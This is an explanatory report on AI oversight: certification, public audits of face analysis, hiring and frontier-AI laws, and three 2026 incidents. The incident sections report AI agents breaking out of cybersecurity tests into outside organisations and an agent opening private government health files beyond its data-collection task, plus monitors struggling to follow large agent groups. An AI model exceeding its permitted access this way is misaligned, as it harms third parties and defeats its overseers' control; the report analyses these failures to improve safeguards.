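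### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

A company that wants an outside certificate can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct problems. It can leave out some of the listed controls if it explains why.

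An outside certifier examines documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the system works as described. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Certified companies include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, each for a defined set of products or activities.

The certificate helps a customer check whether a supplier has somebody in charge of AI risks and a process for handling complaints. It does not certify that a model is safe, accurate or fair. Two companies can hold the same certificate with very different safeguards, because each decides, within limits, how much risk to accept. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. European standards bodies are writing a separate quality-management standard for the Act. That standard has to focus on people's health, safety and rights as well as the organisation's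 own aims.

Certification audits can fail badly, as they did with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, audited the manufacturer's quality system for years while it secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. The manufacturer knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence before they arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. EU rules now require unannounced audits of medical device makers.

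In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that American plants certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than comparable plants without it. This conflicts with the results for certification under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, so management certificates may help only under some conditions. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be similar evidence on whether it reduces harm from AI.

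### Re-testing commercial face analysis

Outsiders can also test a product directly and publish the maker's name. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well commercial software identified gender in 1,270 photographs of politicians from Africa and Europe. The software made by far the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about 15 months after the original measurements, and added two companies to it. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

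| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study improved greatly, although no law required them to. Amazon and Kairos, which the study had not named, did worse in 2018 than any of the three. This is good evidence that publicity helped, but nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed in 2017, so they may have improved too. The named companies also knew which kind of test they had failed and could have concentrated on passing it next time.

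In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and others warned that an audit can lead a company to improve the tested task without making the product acceptable for other uses. More accurate gender classification doesn't settle whether police should use face recognition, for instance. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. In 2022, Microsoft began withdrawing the feature that guessed gender from faces. The audits probably contributed to these decisions, but so did the protests and years of campaigning.

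Public testing worked unusually well here because the researchers could buy access to the software cheaply, the errors were easy to count and the companies cared about their reputations. A job candidate can't run thousands of test applications through an employer's private software, and outside researchers can't test a model that a frontier developer uses only internally. In those cases, outsiders may need a law that gives them access before they can test the system.

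### Whether mandates or their design are at fault

Critics of AI mandates can cite Local Law 144 as evidence that legal duties produce paperwork instead of safety. Employers can satisfy the law by publishing a number that candidates rarely see, and can avoid it by changing how they describe the manager's role. Under SB 53, developers likewise write their own frameworks. On this view, a stricter law would only produce longer documents, because companies know more about their systems than any regulator and will always find the cheapest way to comply.

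Mandates can also burden small firms more than large ones. A $20,000 audit costs 2% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $1 million and 0.002% for one that earns $1 billion. Evidence from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives some support to this concern. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. They studied the supply of apps and its value to users, so their result doesn't show whether the lost apps had endangered privacy.

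The objection that regulation burdens small firms is much stronger against the EU's high-risk rules, which cover small developers of hiring or medical software, than against SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The AI Act gives small companies simpler paperwork and lower limits on fines, but they still have to test and document their systems. Good standards would help small companies most, because they often can't pay lawyers to interpret vague requirements as large companies can.

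Defenders of mandates reply that these laws were badly designed and barely enforced. New York City let employers decide whether the law applied, and its enforcement agency missed most of the possible violations that state auditors found. California dropped outside audits and set a reporting threshold so high that agents could hack another company without triggering it. The Gujarat experiment best supports this reply, since changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked reduced pollution without changing the legal limits.

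The defenders have the better argument on Local Law 144, because the state's review suggests that the quality of the city's checks was at least part of the problem. The critics have a stronger case about what an audit measures. More enforcement would mostly lead more employers to publish impact ratios, which don't show whether a hiring tool chooses good candidates or treats disabled applicants fairly.

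Lawmakers may also have to accept a weak design to get a law passed. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, but the governor vetoed it. Companies that would have to comply can lobby against audits and high penalties before a disaster, when few voters are paying attention. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 in 2026, within weeks of its own incident, suggests that this can change quickly. Lawmakers who prepare amendments in advance can use such moments.

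Some improvements would take little extra work. New York City could require every large employer to state each year whether it uses automated hiring tools and, if it claims an exemption, why. A false statement would then itself be a violation, and inspectors could check a random sample. California could lower its reporting threshold to include any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, even if no one is hurt. Developers would have to report more incidents, but they already investigate the serious ones, so much of the extra work would be sending the state their findings.

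## Incidents in which a known safeguard was missing

Investigating an AI incident can reveal facts that published frameworks and scorecards leave out, such as who could have switched on a safeguard and how long a fault went unnoticed. Some of these facts can be traced in the public record for three cases from 2026. The cases concern sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests, and an agent that opened private files on an Australian government health portal.

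Incident reports are a poor guide to how well safeguards work in general, because they leave out harm that safeguards prevented. Suppose 100 companies use a filter and 10 don't, and five companies in each group have an incident. Half of the reported incidents will involve companies that used the filter, which makes it look useless, even though companies without it were ten times as likely to have an incident. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Whether that is true of a particular incident depends on how effective the missing safeguard would have been.

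### Sexualised images made with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes Grok, which is available in its own app and on Musk's social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok undress real people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

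The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these showed women. About 2% showed someone whom Google's Gemini model classified as appearing 18 or younger. The study didn't measure whether the people shown had consented, so it doesn't show what share of the images was abusive. A model's estimate of whether someone is 17 or 19 is also unreliable.

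The missing safeguard was a block on requests to put real people in revealing clothing. How quickly xAI added one is the best evidence that it could have done so earlier. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says that xAI stopped people from using the standalone Grok service to make or view such images around the time Ofcom opened an investigation in January. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that X also introduced measures against explicit edits, which Ofcom welcomed on 15 January while continuing its investigation. The company had already been marking Grok's images as AI-generated in 2025, but a watermark doesn't help a person whose undressed picture is being shared around a school.

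Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X first responded publicly by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The threat of punishment may deter some users, but the warning left the tool unchanged, and users are penalized only after the image has been made.

Regulators reacted within days. The dates below come mainly from Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) and its February update (2026). The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* is the source for the order to keep documents, and Vergnolle is the source for the start of the EU ban.

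| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom asked X to explain itself by 9 January |
| Early January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened an investigation |
| 3 February | The UK's data protection regulator began investigating X and xAI |
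| 6 February | Making or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent became illegal in the UK |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content and complaints |
| Early December | An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect |

Since March 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act had required X to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse. But the Act covers search services, pornography and services where users share content. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the web, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or other users can see it. Ofcom could therefore investigate how the images spread on X, but not how people made illegal ones in the standalone Grok service. The data protection regulator could investigate more broadly, because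 a photograph of a person can be personal data, and it is examining whether xAI built in appropriate safeguards.

Ofcom nevertheless got xAI to restrict the standalone service. A company may be more willing to cooperate when the same regulator is investigating its sister company and can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. This kind of influence has narrow limits. SpaceXAI later blocked pornographic images in the standalone service only for people with UK internet addresses.

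*UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) says Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people after the restrictions began, even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on the platform. Neither report gives a failure rate for the restrictions. AI Forensics could estimate one by repeating its count for a week after the restrictions began.

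Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on X. It had found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X, and X corrected this. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has. The British record suggests it needs both, because the law had a gap for standalone chatbots but already covered X, where the images spread.

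A working block would probably have prevented most of this wave, because Grok's editing tool was on the same website as the photographs and the audience. Some users would have switched to an open-weight model or a specialised undressing app, but they would have had to find the tool and upload the result themselves, and many people who typed a request on impulse would not have bothered.

### Agents that broke out of tests

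Developers test whether AI agents can attack computer systems. These tests are safe only if the agents can't reach other people's systems. Bengio and colleagues recommend the familiar precautions of confining agents to a controlled environment, giving each one only the access its task requires, monitoring it while it runs, and being able to stop it.

OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Either its monitoring didn't cover what the agents were doing, or nobody acted on the warnings in time.

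On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations, dating back to April, that staff had misconfigured (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic had a method for containing its models but had not applied it properly, which is a failure of fidelity in the earlier formula.

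Such mistakes become likely when a developer runs many tests. If each of 500 test environments has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrongly configured, the chance that at least one is wrong is 92%. An independent check that catches nine in ten of these mistakes lowers that chance to 22%. The check is ordinary engineering, but somebody has to require it even when a test is urgent.

Few outsiders could require the missing safeguard. SB 53 left such precautions to each developer's own framework, and California decided that the law didn't require a report of the Hugging Face attack. The voluntary White House Accord came two months later. Organisations whose systems the agents had entered therefore depended on the developers to tell them, and Anthropic disclosed the problem publicly more than three months after some of its tests.

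Anthropic then stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI also paused part of its training, for two weeks. It announced a much broader pause after a training agent reached an outside service on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported. That incident suggests the changes OpenAI made over the summer were not enough.

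Complete isolation would have protected other organisations whatever the agents attempted, if staff had configured it correctly. But many useful tasks need an internet connection, and safety then depends on monitoring. A monitor that judges one agent at a time may miss what a large group is doing together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Bengio and colleagues describe managing systems with many agents as an area of continuing research, so the safeguard missing in this case was still partly undeveloped.

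### The Medicare portal

Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics through a government website. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data also opened private files on that site containing general Medicare data. There was no sign that it had obtained citizens' personal information, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, relaying a report in the Guardian.

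OpenAI noticed the incident in August and told the government in mid-September. It sent the message to a low-level public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. About a week earlier, Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. HeadTopics, which reposts news stories, also says the agent broke no existing law and police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

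OpenAI could have reduced the risk by limiting the agent to public pages and monitoring it more closely, and the government could have done so by keeping the private files out of reach. The government's Protective Security Policy Framework tells agencies that consistently applying basic cybersecurity remains their best defence against frontier AI. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said an official review had found the government's protections to be very good, according to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has not released the full review, so outsiders can't tell whether the portal had a weakness that staff should have fixed.

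In 2024, an Australian Senate committee called for an AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. Most of the 64 experts in a later exercise found existing laws inadequate for all five AI threats they examined, according to the organisers' press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (EIN Presswire, 2025). But in its National AI Plan, the government dropped the mandatory guardrails it had once proposed. It created an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no legal powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

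The government changed course on 10 November 2026, when it accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review of the incident and announced that it would legislate mandatory protections, enforced by a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published draft legislation, a start date or penalty levels, or defined which companies the rules would cover. The table compares the six proposed duties with the events of June to September. Its right-hand column is a judgement, since the duties could end up strict or lenient.

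| Proposed duty | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls throughout development and use | Could have restricted the agent or revealed the breach before August |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Could have led OpenAI to plan for agents that exceed a harmless task |
| Allow independent evaluation | Could have found the problem if evaluators had tested ordinary data collection |
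| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Could have removed most of the delay between August and mid-September |
| Publish a safety and security framework | Little, without someone to check that the company followed it |
| Respond to updated standards | Little in June, but could help prevent a repeat |

The duty to maintain security controls, provided it includes monitoring, matters more here than rapid notification, which gets the most attention in the review. Rapid notification would not have prevented the breach. If the deadline ran from discovery, the government would still have known nothing between June and August. Such a deadline also doesn't encourage a company to look for problems.

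HeadTopics reported that Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly found weakness and now take about ten hours. If he is right, a month's delay gives other attackers plenty of time to exploit the same weakness.

The review also suggests that prosecutors might charge a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. But heavy penalties can discourage reporting. Suppose a company that cares only about money would pay A$2 million for an incident it reports and A$20 million for one it hides. It will report only if it sees more than a 10% chance of getting caught. Reducing the penalty for reported incidents to A$500,000 lowers that threshold to 2.5%. The review recommends exploring protections of this sort, which would limit how regulators can use what a company voluntarily discloses. Piper Alderman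 notes that the government's announcement of the new duties didn't mention such protections.

The plan will also need skilled staff. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked who would test the models and investigate incidents, and how anyone would know that these people were capable of it.

### Who can enforce a safeguard

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research into industrial disasters to argue that AI developers pay too much attention to individual components. (AUC is a common score for how well a model tells two categories apart.) Filters, benchmarks and audits can help, but how much harm they prevent depends on the people with authority to act on them. For example, a voluntary test achieves little if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it.

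Kroll and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Engineers had warned repeatedly that a launch in cold weather was more likely to fail, but NASA and its contractor were under pressure to launch. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The risk department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

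Kroll and colleagues also describe organisations that shift responsibility onto operators and users who have little control over the system. X's first statement about Grok fits this description. Users who asked for abusive images were responsible for what they did, but only the company could change what Grok would generate.

Kroll and colleagues point to how large technology companies keep their websites running as a better model. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once a service has used up its allowance, engineers can delay new launches. Leaders can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and leads to a written review. A developer could treat agent tests the same way and suspend a type of test after a fixed number of boundary violations, so that nobody has to argue for a pause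 under pressure. Kroll and colleagues caution that reliability is good for business, and they expect that where safety isn't, regulation will have to bind the company.

Their argument explains the Grok case well, since the company had a usable safeguard and the power to switch it on. It explains the agent incidents less fully. Authority to stop an agent helps only if somebody can see what it is doing, and for large groups of agents that is partly an unsolved technical problem. Kroll and colleagues correctly answer that complex software has long behaved in surprising ways, but this doesn't provide a way to monitor those agents.

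Hindsight is another difficulty, both in disaster research and in the three cases here. Suppose engineers give a serious warning before 200 of 1,000 launches, and managers ignore every warning. Four of those 200 launches end in disaster, and none of the other 800 do. Every investigation will find an ignored warning, but the other 196 ignored warnings came before launches that went well. The managers were still wrong to dismiss the warnings, because one came before every launch that failed. But the risk was 2% each time, and after a disaster it is easy to write as though the outcome had been certain.

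Companies could supply the missing comparison by recording every release or test that went ahead despite a failed check, including those that did no harm. Aviation and medicine already have systems that protect people who report hazards, and the Australian review recommends exploring protection for reports of near misses. Researchers could use the companies' records to work out how often overruling a warning leads to harm and which warnings should stop a launch.
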